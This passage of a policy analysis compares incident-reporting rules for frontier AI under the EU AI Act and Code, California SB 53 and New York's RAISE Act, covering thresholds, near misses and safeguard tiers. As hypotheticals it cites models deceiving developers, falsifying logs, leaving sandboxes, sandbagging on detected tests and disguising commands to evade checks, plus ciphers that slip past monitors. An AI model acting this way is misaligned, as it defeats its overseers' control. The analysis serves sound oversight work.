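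The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also had a reasonable-belief rule, but it covered a wider range of events. Its definition of a "safety incident" included the theft or escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, provided the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers would therefore have had to report some safeguard failures even if no harm followed. The 2026 amendment repealed this version, which was a serious loss for calibration.

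### Five test events

The table below applies the three laws to five invented events. In each event, all three laws cover the model, its developer has signed the EU Code and knows the facts given, and the model has not deceived its developer.

| Event | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives expert advice on making a chemical weapon, with no known harm | No. None of the four harms has occurred. | No. There may be a catastrophic risk, but no harm has resulted from it. | No, for the same reason. Fear of future harm is not enough. |
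| The user follows the advice and injures one person | Yes, if the injury is serious. The advice led to it indirectly. | Unsettled, probably no. One injury is enough only on the broad reading of "materialization". | Unsettled, probably no, as in California. |
| A thief copies the model's weights, but nobody is injured | Unsettled, probably yes. The Code sets a deadline for weight theft, but Article 3(49) does not list it. | No. The theft must result in death or bodily injury. | No, as in California. The repealed version might have required a report. |
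| An unsupervised agent defrauds people of $20 million | Unsettled, probably yes. The loss is large, but "harm to property" may not include lost money. | Probably no. Fraud is listed conduct, but the loss is a fiftieth of the threshold. | Probably no, as in California. |
| An agent shuts down a hospital's computer system for two days | Yes, if a patient dies or suffers serious harm. Otherwise unsettled, because the system came back. | Yes, if the shutdown was a loss of control and injured a patient. If nobody was hurt, no. | As in California, but a reasonable belief that a patient was injured is enough. |

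In the first two events, the chatbot gave the same advice and the filter missed it in the same way. Whether a report exists depends on what the user did next, which the developer may not know.

In the hospital case, whether the state laws require a report also depends on who controlled the agent. Suppose a criminal ordered the agent to attack the hospital and supervised it throughout, and ten patients died. The loss-of-control condition would probably not apply, because the agent did what its user wanted. Ten deaths are also below the catastrophic threshold, which applies to cyberattacks only if they lack meaningful human oversight. California might therefore not require a report of the ten deaths, although it would require one if the agent had escaped human control and injured a single patient. The EU definition covers both cases.

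The fraud shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Gomez and colleagues compare the AI laws with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial companies to report major computer incidents. Its criteria include a financial impact of more than €100,000, more than 100,000 affected clients, and a disruption lasting more than 24 hours. A $20 million loss is far above DORA's financial threshold and far below California's.

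### Testing reporting criteria on real incidents

Gomez and colleagues also tested criteria of this kind on real events. They began with 27 possible criteria from AI regulation and from reporting rules in fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight. An assessor applies these in order, starting with whether AI helped cause the incident. Later criteria include the incident's severity, its spread across borders and its connection to earlier incidents. The assessor then escalates the incident for international coordination, issues an alert so that others can share information or offer support, or discards it.

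The researchers applied these steps to ten incidents. For each one, they asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert, and three to no action. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which the role of AI was easy to identify. One was a spying campaign linked to China, whose operators used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic's own monitoring detected the campaign and connected the model to it. By contrast, the assessors discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and the accused already knew some toxicology.

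The criteria were harder to apply to small harms that accumulate. Users of the Grok chatbot created about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on their severity scale, but that millions together reach 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic). They escalated the case because their criteria allow assessors to combine incidents with a shared cause. But the paper also reports that the case reached only level 3 in each category of harm when measured against the scale's numerical descriptions, which isn't entirely consistent with that estimate. The escalation therefore seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement of the case as a whole.

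Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires developers to combine small incidents in this way. SB 53's catastrophic threshold applies to "a single incident", so a hundred separate frauds of $20 million each would not reach it, although together they would cost $2 billion. The EU Code lets signatories put similar serious incidents in one report, so there may be fewer reports than incidents, but this only saves paperwork for events that are already reportable.

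Some harms have no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A law that required reports only after an incident would give developers no obvious moment to report these harms, and one that treated the continuing problem as an incident would require reports constantly. The researchers suggest that developers instead monitor these harms continuously and report abnormal increases, as banks do with fraud losses.

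That would be much closer to what analysts need for calibration, because they could track a rate. But companies would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI has published figures on signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has studied conversations with "disempowerment potential". These categories overlap, but analysts could not combine them into one rate.

### Harm that the developer cannot see

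The study's most serious objection to harm-based criteria is that the person who sees the cause often can't see the harm. A developer may find a conversation in which its model gave instructions for a poison, but it doesn't know what the user did afterwards, so it can't tell whether the legal threshold has been crossed. A doctor may treat someone for that poison without knowing that a chatbot was involved. Gomez and colleagues call this *detection asymmetry*.

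New York's reasonable-belief rule helps only if some evidence of the injury reaches the developer. The Code is more useful here because it obliges signatories to check police reports and the media for that evidence. But a news report about a poisoning is unlikely to mention a chatbot unless investigators have searched the suspect's computer. California instead lets large developers choose how to identify critical safety incidents, and requires them to describe their method in their published frameworks.

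The researchers propose that a few kinds of event, including help with weapons and the theft of model weights, should require immediate escalation without proof of harm. They would reserve this for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if no one acts, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. They base the proposal on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. The comparison is imperfect because smallpox has an accepted diagnosis, while experts could disagree about whether a chatbot's answer gave real help with a weapon. Weight theft is easier to define, so requiring organisations to report it automatically would probably cause fewer disputes.

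The study is limited evidence about the laws themselves, because the researchers tested their own eight criteria on the ten incidents and then compared the lessons with the text of SB 53 and the AI Act. They selected the incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so the five escalations out of ten do not show that such laws would catch half of all incidents. They also acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently.

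*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found some of the same gaps in a survey of rules that included the EU's. Related incidents that were individually too small to report were not counted together, and developers had no duty to report near misses. This suggests that the gaps are common, but the confirmation is not fully independent, because Schwab was also an author of the earlier study and both projects came from the same research programme.

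### The events that remain

Suppose a weapons filter fails 1,000 times in a year, one failure in a hundred leads to a serious injury, and the developer learns of one such injury in five. The developer would then expect to make two reports a year under EU law, or one if a stronger safeguard tier halved the number of failures. With so few reports, the stronger tier could easily have more than the weaker one by chance. Under the Poisson model, the weaker tier would have no reports in about 14% of years, and the stronger tier in about 37%. On the narrow reading, California and New York would receive no reports under either tier unless a single attack killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

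The few reported events would also depend on much besides the safeguards. Whether harmful advice leads to an injury depends on the user's skill, the availability of materials, and whether the police intervene. If the police became better at stopping poisoners, reports would fall, and an analyst might credit the developer's filter.

Reports will also over-represent events that are easy to trace to a model. An AI agent's activity logs may show each step that led to damage, but there may be no visible connection between a model's advice and what someone does with it months later. The state laws strengthen this bias by requiring a report after a single bodily injury from a loss of control, but probably only after more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from weapons advice. An analyst in California might therefore find several accidents involving agents and no weapons cases, and conclude that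 the weapons filters worked well, even if they had failed far more often than the controls on agents.

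## Near misses and other events without harm

If a weapons filter fails 1,000 times in a year and ten of those failures each contribute to a serious injury, the other 990 are *near misses*, events in which a safeguard failed or was bypassed, or a hazard arose, without the harm that could have followed. An analyst could learn far more about the filter from the near misses than from the ten injuries, but very few near misses reach a regulator under the three laws.

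### Two safeguards, one count of harm

Developers usually use several safeguards. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers screen requests and answers with fast automatic classifiers, run slower checks on flagged conversations, and periodically review their logs for failures that the fast classifiers missed.

Suppose a developer uses a filter that checks each request and a monitor that follows whole conversations and cuts off a user before the instructions are complete. The table compares two invented tiers that use both. For simplicity, every attempt that gets past both safeguards causes reportable harm.

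| | Tier A | Tier B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get help with a weapon | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts the filter misses | 1,000 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
| Of those, attempts the monitor also misses | 10 (1%) | 10 (10%) |
| Harm reports | 10 | 10 |
| Near misses | 990 | 90 |

The harm reports are identical, although Tier A's filter is ten times as leaky as Tier B's. If N is the number of attempts, a the share that the filter misses and b the share of those that the monitor also misses, then:

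harmful events = N × a × b

near misses = N × a × (1 − b)

Harm reports alone give only the product of the three numbers. If near misses are also reported, an analyst can calculate b, the monitor's failure rate, by dividing the number of harmful events by the total number of harmful events and near misses. This gives 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%, for Tier A and 10 ÷ 100, or 10%, for Tier B. N cancels out, so the analyst doesn't need to know how many people tried to get help with a weapon. Measuring the filter still requires N, or at least good reason to think that both tiers faced a similar number of attempts.

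Near misses are also numerous enough to reveal a change. Suppose Tier A's developer installs a better filter that halves both near misses and harmful events. Near misses would fall from 990 to 495, a drop too large to attribute to luck. The expected number of harmful events would fall from ten to five, and a one-sided test on those two counts gives a p-value of about 15%, so that improvement could easily be luck.

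Near misses also show how the monitor performs on attempts that have already got past the filter. A developer that tests the two safeguards separately and multiplies their failure rates assumes that they fail independently. But if half the attempts that get past Tier A's filter use a cipher that the monitor can't decode either, about 500 attempts will succeed instead of ten.

The calculation works only if the developer learns of the harm. If it learns of two harmful events in Tier A instead of ten, the monitor's apparent failure rate is 2 ÷ 992, or 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. An attempt that passes both safeguards and leads to no known harm appears in neither count.

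### A model that deceives its developer

The state laws cover events without harm mainly through the fourth condition for a critical safety incident. Under *California SB 53* (2025), this condition applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. New York uses the same condition. The condition doesn't require anyone to be hurt, but three qualifiers narrow it.

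The model must deceive its developer, so an agent that deceives only a customer, for example by saying it has tested some software when it hasn't, would not qualify. An agent that falsifies the activity logs its developer uses to supervise it probably would. The condition also excludes cases where people trick a model, so it would not cover any of the 990 near misses in Tier A.

SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques". Suppose an agent finds an unguarded network connection and uses it to leave its isolated work environment. The developer's controls have failed, but the developer could argue that the agent openly used a gap and deceived nobody. The glossary of the *Safety & Security Chapter* in the European Commission's Code of Practice defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. This covers a model deliberately performing badly when it detects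 a test. If developers in California borrowed this definition, they might conclude that they need not report a single lie.

The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is reasonable because a company that ran more of these tests would otherwise seem to have a more dangerous model. However, it leaves out the events that are easiest to turn into a rate, since a developer knows exactly how many tests it ran.

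The exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception. If a model hides its actions from the developer during a test of its hacking skills, the developer might therefore have to report the event, provided it met the remaining qualifier.

The hardest qualifier to apply is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". SB 53 does not say what the increase should be measured against. A developer that had already assumed its model might try to deceive it could argue that the event revealed no additional risk. A more optimistic developer would have to raise its risk estimate and report the same event. The more cautious developer would then have the worse reporting record only if it reported voluntarily.

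It is also unclear whether an attempt meets the condition if another safeguard stopped it. Suppose a model disguises a forbidden command as routine maintenance, the automatic check lets it through, and an engineer notices and cancels it. On one reading, catastrophic risk did not increase, because the controls as a whole worked. On another, the attempt shows that the model will try to evade supervision and can get past one of the checks, which is a reason to think the risk was higher than the developer believed. The second reading fits the wording better, because the condition refers to what the event *demonstrates* about risk and does not require the model to succeed. Under that reading, developers would also report some of the cases analysts need, in which one safeguard fails and another holds.

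Even on this reading, the reports would cover only the safeguards that keep a model under its developer's control, not the filters meant to stop human users from misusing it.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

California also receives information about models that developers use internally, for example to write code or run experiments. Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose in writing.

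These summaries arrive on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong, so they could include the figures missing from incident reports. Examples are how many tasks a company's agents performed in a quarter, how often the agents tried to get around a control, and which controls stopped those attempts.

But California's law does not require any of these figures. It requires a summary of an assessment, which may be a company's opinion that the risk remains low. Developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but they do not have to count such events. A company whose agents tried to evade a control 40 times could send the same short summary as one whose agents never did.

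The Act prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A summary that denied known evasions might break this rule, but one that left out routine attempts that the controls had stopped would be harder to challenge.

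The summaries also exclude use by the public, where most attempts to misuse a chatbot occur. At best, they could help an analyst assess the safeguards on a developer's own agents.

### Near misses in the European Code

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses, but the Code of Practice mentions them. Measure 9.2 of the Code lists what a serious-incident report must contain. The last item is any pattern the signatory has found while monitoring its model that "can reasonably be assumed to be connected to the serious incident". The Code gives "individual or aggregate data on near misses" as an example.

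Under this measure, a signatory therefore has to send near-miss data only after a serious incident, and only if the near misses appear connected to it. A signatory whose filter failed 990 times without serious harm would have nothing to report. If the next failure contributed to a death, the earlier ones could become reportable as a pattern.

The first report would not have to include near-miss patterns, because it needs only the first seven of the nine items and these patterns are the ninth. The signatory adds them to later updates as they become available and must include them in the final report.

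Tying near-miss reports to a serious incident badly biases the data for calibrating safeguard tiers. Suppose two developers each have 990 near misses of the same kind, and one also has a death. The AI Office may receive 990 near-miss reports from the developer with the death and none from the other. An analyst who took the reports at face value would conclude that only that developer's filter leaks. If a tier prevented every serious incident, the AI Office would receive no near-miss data about it, and could not tell whether the tier had a wide margin of safety or had depended on its last safeguard to prevent harm.

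The developers themselves should have better records. In the Code's tenth recital, signatories recognise that information leading up to an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of it, so they need to track it beforehand. They must keep what they gather under the incident-reporting commitment for at least five years. They must also consider near misses when they identify a model's risks. Near misses and serious incidents involving their own or similar models can oblige them to reassess their safety framework.

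Some information about events without harm may reach the AI Office indirectly. A signatory that changes its framework must give the Office the new version within five business days, with a log of how and why it changed. The Office might learn from the log that repeated filter failures had led to a new safeguard. But the signatory could describe the change in general terms, and it would have nothing to send if a reassessment led to no change.

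Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for further information needed to assess compliance. The Commission might use this power to obtain near-miss records when it suspects a breach. Routinely collecting such records from every provider, including those with no apparent problem, would be harder to justify under Article 91.

### What the 24-country comparison measured

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a broader comparison, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, in November 2026. It assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. On the indicator "Risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing mechanisms", six countries received one of the top two grades, which the study describes as having relatively stable arrangements. This figure does not measure how many countries have near-miss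 reporting.

According to the study's appendix, the second-highest grade required a country to have an official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a published record since 2024 of officials receiving or handling an actual incident. Near misses did not count toward this grade. The highest grade also required arrangements for sharing incident information, and either rules that cover near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database.

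A country could therefore get the highest grade without covering near misses. Another country might require developers to report every near miss, yet get a lower grade because it had not published a record of handling an incident. The researchers checked near-miss coverage separately for each country, but the World Internet Conference published only the combined grades, so six out of 24 is neither an estimate nor an upper limit for the number of countries that cover near misses.

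Even a separate count would need careful reading. The researchers asked whether a country's reporting rules covered "near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks", and could count state laws towards the result. The United States might therefore have passed because of California's deception condition, even though that condition excludes nearly all failures of a weapons filter.

Schwab and colleagues found that developers had no duty to report near misses. This evidence is more direct, though it comes from a different group of jurisdictions. Sidhu and colleagues likewise write that mature high-risk industries systematically monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

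### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation is the best-known of these industries, and it began collecting reports of near misses after a crash that such a report could have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

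The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use their own words to describe unsafe events, including near collisions, misheard instructions, confusing charts and flights at the wrong altitude. Accidents have a separate, mandatory reporting system.

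NASA protects people who report by removing names and other identifying details before it shares a report. FAA rules also prohibit the FAA from using a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Someone who breaks a rule by mistake can avoid a fine or a suspended licence by filing within ten days, if they meet certain conditions. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source.

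This protection encourages reports but distorts the counts. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude has more reason to file than one who found a chart confusing but made no error, because the controller may have noticed the mistake. If controllers got new software that flagged every altitude error, more pilots would file to protect themselves, even if errors were no more common than before. The number of reports of a problem is at best a minimum for how often it occurred, and NASA warns users of the data that reports are voluntary and do not show how often an event occurs.

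*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI models while they are in use, discusses what AI governance could learn from aviation. It takes up the scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU's system would improve if reporting were separate from liability and independent authorities investigated incidents. In American aviation, NASA receives confidential reports, the FAA enforces the rules and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. Without separate roles, according to the paper, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

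The AI Office receives incident reports and is part of the Commission, which can fine the companies that send them. The Code's signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is much weaker than a promise not to use the report against them.

Another difference is that aviation's system protects individuals, while the AI laws mainly expect reports from companies. An airline may never learn that one of its pilots misread a chart unless the pilot volunteers it. At an AI developer, the engineer who notices a filter failure may have to persuade a manager to report it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code recommended that the AI Office set up its own whistleblower channel that allows anonymous communication, because they considered the existing legal protection inadequate. Such a channel could bring in near misses that a company had decided not to report,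 although these reports would be even less suitable for calculating rates.

### Whether near misses predict accidents

Aviation's experience supports collecting near misses, but other industries have drawn wrong conclusions from counts of minor events. In 1931, the American insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers inferred that reducing minor events would reduce major injuries in proportion.

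Near misses are evidence about the risk of serious accidents only if both have the same causes. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers after a tower was overfilled with flammable liquid. An independent panel led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, found in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were under control. Fewer workers were slipping or hurting their backs, but those injuries have little to do with the causes of an explosion. The panel's evidence concerned minor injuries rather than near misses, but the objection applies to both. For example, a fall in the number of chatbot users who get past a filter for chemical weapons would not show whether thieves could copy the model's weights.

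The reply is to compare near misses only with accidents that could happen in the same way. The two crews near Dulles had misunderstood the same kind of clearance. The space shuttle is a similar case. Two rubber seals protected each joint in its boosters, and on several flights hot gas got past the first seal while the second held. On a cold morning in January 1986, both seals in one joint failed and Challenger was destroyed, killing its crew of seven. The earlier damage had revealed the weakness, but managers took those flights' safe return as a sign that the design was safe.

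Systematic evidence is more limited. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) compared accidents and near misses on British railways and found qualified support for the idea that they have the same causes. They also argued that earlier researchers had often confused this idea with Heinrich's ratios. Near misses may have the same causes as accidents even if the ratio between their numbers varies.

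In the two-safeguard example, the request gets past the filter in both the near misses and the harmful events, so the near misses are good evidence about the filter. But the people the monitor catches may be less skilled than those who get past it. An expert attacker might use a method that appears in none of the 990 near misses, and an analyst who studied only those would then learn only how well the tier works against amateurs. Near misses are therefore more useful for testing whether a safeguard performs as expected against common attacks than against the rare attack that a high tier may exist to stop.

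### Millions of blocked requests

A regulator would also have to handle a large number of reports. A popular chatbot may block millions of requests, many of them harmless questions that set off a cautious filter. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider reporting duty would burden both developers and authorities, particularly if officials had to review each report by hand. Developers already struggle with the number of alerts from their own monitoring systems.

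Most blocked requests, however, are not near misses, because a filter that recognises an attempt and stops it has worked. In Tier A, the filter blocks 9,000 attempts, and the monitor stops another 990 that get past it. Of these blocked attempts, only the 990 show a failure of the filter. A regulator needs only a count of the 9,000, to help establish how many attempts there were.

Developers could provide that number as an aggregate. Each month, they might report total requests, filter blocks, attempts caught by the monitor and known harmful events, broken down by model version and safeguards in force. These totals could replace thousands of individual reports, but companies would need common definitions. If a developer made its filter more sensitive, the filter would block more homework questions, and the developer's figures would appear to show a rise in attempted weapons work.

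Sampling could correct for this. Suppose a developer blocks a million requests, and independent reviewers examine 1,000 of them at random and find 20 serious attempts. They could estimate that the million included about 20,000 serious attempts, with a 95% interval of roughly 12,000 to 31,000. Reading 1,000 conversations is manageable, but a sample this small would almost certainly miss a new kind of attack that occurred only once in a million requests.

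A severity cut-off would deal with rare events. Developers could report a near miss individually if serious harm would have been likely had the last safeguard failed, and include the rest in the totals. Companies would have to judge what could have happened, so two of them might classify the same event differently. Regulators could reduce this disagreement by naming specific events, as Gomez and colleagues propose for help with weapons and the theft of model weights.

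Sidhu and colleagues cite a proposal by Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to require reports of all incidents and near misses regardless of severity. One argument for this is that it would catch small harms that accumulate. Aggregate counts would reveal many of these harms with much less work, if the categories were narrow enough to show which kind of harm was growing.

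Mandatory and voluntary reports can also serve different purposes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considered the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Aviation requires reports of accidents and has a protected, voluntary system for most other events. NASA receives about 100,000 voluntary reports a year. Its analysts screen all of them but fully analyze only some, which works because they are looking for new hazards and do not need a complete count.

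To calibrate safeguard tiers, an AI regulator would need both voluntary accounts of safeguard failures and a complete count of them. Voluntary accounts could explain how an unfamiliar attack got past a filter, while mandatory monthly totals could show whether such failures were becoming more common under a particular tier. California's reporting system provides for neither. It encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models voluntarily, but those incidents must meet the same four conditions as the ones developers are required to report.

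## Whether a report identifies the safeguards in force

When a developer reports an event, an analyst still has to work out which safeguards were active at the time. California and New York do not require developers to provide this information. The European Code of Practice requires much of it, but often not until months after the incident.

### What each report must contain

The two state laws list the same four items. California's list is the same in the original bill and in the current state code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The European column below follows Measure 9.2 in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's safety chapter.

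| Information | California and New York | European Code |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date of the incident | Start and end dates, or best approximations |
| Why it is reportable | Reasons the incident qualifies | No separate item |
| What happened | Short and plain statement | Chain of events, the harm, and the victim or affected group |
| Model | Not listed | Model involved, with a description of the evidence of its involvement |
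| Model version | Not listed | Not listed separately |
| Safeguard tier | Not listed | Not listed |
| Safeguard failure | Not listed | Part of the root cause analysis |
| Internal use | Whether the incident was associated with it | Not listed separately |
| Response | Not listed | What the developer has done or intends to do, and what it recommends to the authorities |
| Later findings | Optional amended report | Compulsory updates and a final report |

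A developer in California could cover all four items in three sentences. It could say that its model disabled a factory's safety system on 10 October and a worker suffered burns, that this was a loss of control causing bodily injury, and that the incident was unrelated to internal use. Officials would probably ask which model was involved, but the developer would have provided everything on the statutory list.

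The list may be short because developers and members of the public report through the same channel. A nurse who suspects that a chatbot helped someone poison a patient can give a date and a plain description, but she can't know which version of a filter the developer was running. The developer can know this, but neither law requires its report to include more than hers.

Two of the four items sometimes reveal something about safeguards. The first is the explanation of why the event qualifies. If a model has deceived its developer, the developer can hardly explain this without mentioning the controls or monitoring that the model subverted. For the other three conditions, it need only describe the harm and its cause. The second is the internal-use item, which can signal that filters were missing, since a company's own staff may work with a model that lacks the public version's filters. But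 a "no" doesn't show whether the user was an ordinary customer or one with special permissions.

The incident date can also mislead analysts. Both states require the date of the critical safety incident, and under one of the four conditions the incident is the harm itself. If a model gives weapons advice in March and the user carries out an attack in June, the developer could correctly report a date in June. An analyst might then blame a filter that the developer installed between March and June, as could also happen with a filing date. For a loss of control, the natural date is the day the developer lost control, so the same field could give the date of the harm in one report and the date control was lost in another.

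California's form might cover more than the statute requires. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has opened a secure online portal for developers and the public. Its page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to the portal and names the two kinds of submission it accepts, but doesn't list the form's questions. The statute requires a reporting mechanism that "includes" the four items, so Cal OES could presumably add a box for the model version. It is less clear that a developer would have to fill it in, because the statute lets Cal OES make regulations recognising federal reporting standards but gives it no general power to add to developers' duties.

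### The European root cause analysis

The root cause analysis, the eighth of the nine European items, is the most useful for calibration. It must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the user's inputs and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". These mitigations include filters, internal governance and protection against theft, so the analysis should also cover a security lapse that let someone copy the model's weights.

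The wording is a better fit for a filter that missed an attack than for one the developer had switched off, because a filter that wasn't running has neither failed nor been circumvented. But the Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, to which other things of the same kind can be added. The absence of a filter that would have blocked the output is a factor that contributed to it, so a signatory should report that too. The signatory doesn't have to list safeguards that worked, or those that were active but irrelevant.

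The item requiring "the model involved" has a similar ambiguity. The glossary notes that one model may have many versions, for example with different safety mitigations, and defines "model" as the relevant version or versions "as the context requires". An incident happens with a particular version, so the sensible reading is that the report must identify that version. However, under the glossary, "model" in the context of risk assessment and mitigation generally means all the versions that together create the risk. A signatory could cite that sentence to justify giving only the name of the model family.

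The first report need not include the root cause or near-miss patterns, so the root cause can come late. Suppose a developer learns on 5 February that its model contributed to a death. Its first report is due by 15 February, and it must then send updates at least every four weeks, adding the root cause once it finds it. If the developer resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July. The AI Office might therefore wait almost six months to learn that a filter had failed. An incident counts as resolved only when the signatory has taken corrective measures, so a slow response also delays the final report.

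This delay matters most for new safeguards. If a developer introduced a higher tier in January and an analyst compared it with the old one in April, root causes would have been reported for most of the old tier's incidents but not for most of the new tier's. The analyst would have to wait, or compare only incidents with final reports, which would favour the tier whose hardest cases were still open.

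The Code also allows for gaps by having signatories report to the best of their knowledge and at a level of detail that suits the severity of the incident. They must record which information they don't yet have, which is valuable because an analyst learns more from "not yet known" than from a blank.

### The Commission's template

The European Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the information required under Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The form therefore has the Code's strengths, including a field for the root cause, but like the Code it has no separate item for the tier.

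The template also seems to lack a field for the stage of the report. The law firm act legal remarks that one would expect the template to show clearly whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without that field, an analyst who reads a report with no root cause can't easily tell whether the developer looked and found nothing or hasn't finished looking. The analyst might also count two reports of one incident as two incidents.

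The Commission's separate draft form for high-risk systems, the *Reporting Template* (2025), deals with this better. It has different questions for initial, follow-up and final reports, and it lets a provider close a case as a "non-reportable incident" and explain why. An analyst could remove these cases from the count, whereas in California and New York a mistaken report may stay in the files uncorrected.

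Sidhu and colleagues cite the Commission's Article 55 template for general-purpose models, but they probably describe the high-risk form. The template they describe identifies a product by its EU database number, serial or batch number, and software and firmware versions, which suit a medical device or a machine. Their description is therefore weak evidence that the Article 55 template has a field for the model version.

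A provider that has not signed the Code need only report the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires. The state of the safeguards is surely relevant, but the Act doesn't list it. The provider might still use the Commission's template, since the Commission intended it as a way to demonstrate compliance.

### Joining a report to the developer's own documents

An analyst who has only a model's name and a date might find the safeguards in the developer's transparency report. Both state laws require a developer to publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and protections, can serve as this report.

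The compulsory contents are modest. According to the text in AGORA, they include the model's release date, its intended uses and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks. An analyst is most likely to find the safeguards in these summaries. Smaller frontier developers need neither a framework nor the summaries, so they may not have published a safeguard tier.

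Anthropic's current products show how the join can succeed. The company sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Suppose Anthropic reported an incident that began on 10 September 2026 and named Claude Fable 5.1 in its plain statement. The analyst would proceed as follows:

1. The name separates Fable from Mythos, although the underlying model is the same.
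2. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so the date falls within its period of service.
3. The system card current on 10 September gives the safeguards for Fable.
4. The analyst assigns the incident to those safeguards.

Matching the report to the card identifies the safeguards only if the card describes each product's protections, Anthropic did not change them in the nine days after release, and the company uses the product name in its report. If the report gave only the underlying model, which the European glossary arguably permits, readers could not tell which of the two products was involved.

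Now suppose that OpenAI reported a cyberattack on the same date and named GPT-6 Astra. The public and the few testers with full cyber access use this model under the same name, so readers could not tell from the published documents which kind of user was involved. An attack by a member of the public would be evidence that the restrictions failed, but an attack by a tester would not be evidence of how well they work, because testers use the model without them.

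The analyst cannot conclude that the user was a tester on the grounds that the public version refuses such requests, because whether it refuses them is what calibration is supposed to check. An analyst who reasoned this way about every report would attribute all serious cyberattacks to the testers, and the public restrictions would appear to have a perfect record however often they failed.

Even a few incidents that can't be matched to a tier can make a comparison between tiers uninformative. Suppose two tiers have equal exposure and developers report 12 incidents. The analyst can place six in the lower tier and two in the higher, but can't place the other four. If all four belong to the higher tier, each tier has six incidents and the higher tier shows no improvement. If all four belong to the lower tier, the counts are ten and two, a fivefold improvement. The reports are compatible with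 both results, even before the analyst allows for chance.

Leaving out the four unplaced reports would give a ratio of three, but that ratio is reliable only if those reports resemble the others. They probably don't, because special access is a likely reason for a failed join.

### The AI Office's Model Reports

The AI Office has better documents for identifying the safeguards in force than the American states do. A signatory must normally give the Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes all the safety mitigations and their limitations, and compares the model's risks with and without its mitigations. It must also describe the versions on the market or in use, "including differences in systemic risk mitigations".

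The Office should therefore receive an account of Astra's two sets of cyber restrictions, and of any internal version that lacks them. The Office's copy is unredacted except where national security law requires redaction, while the public gets at most a summary. Once an incident report identifies the version, an official could look up its safeguards. If the first report doesn't identify the version, the root cause analysis may do so later.

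Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations for at least ten years after a model's release and provide it if the Office asks. An official could use this description to fill gaps in old reports. That would be difficult in California and New York. Both states require developers to keep any information they redact from published documents, and to do so for five years, but this covers only what developers wrote for publication.

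### Changes between releases

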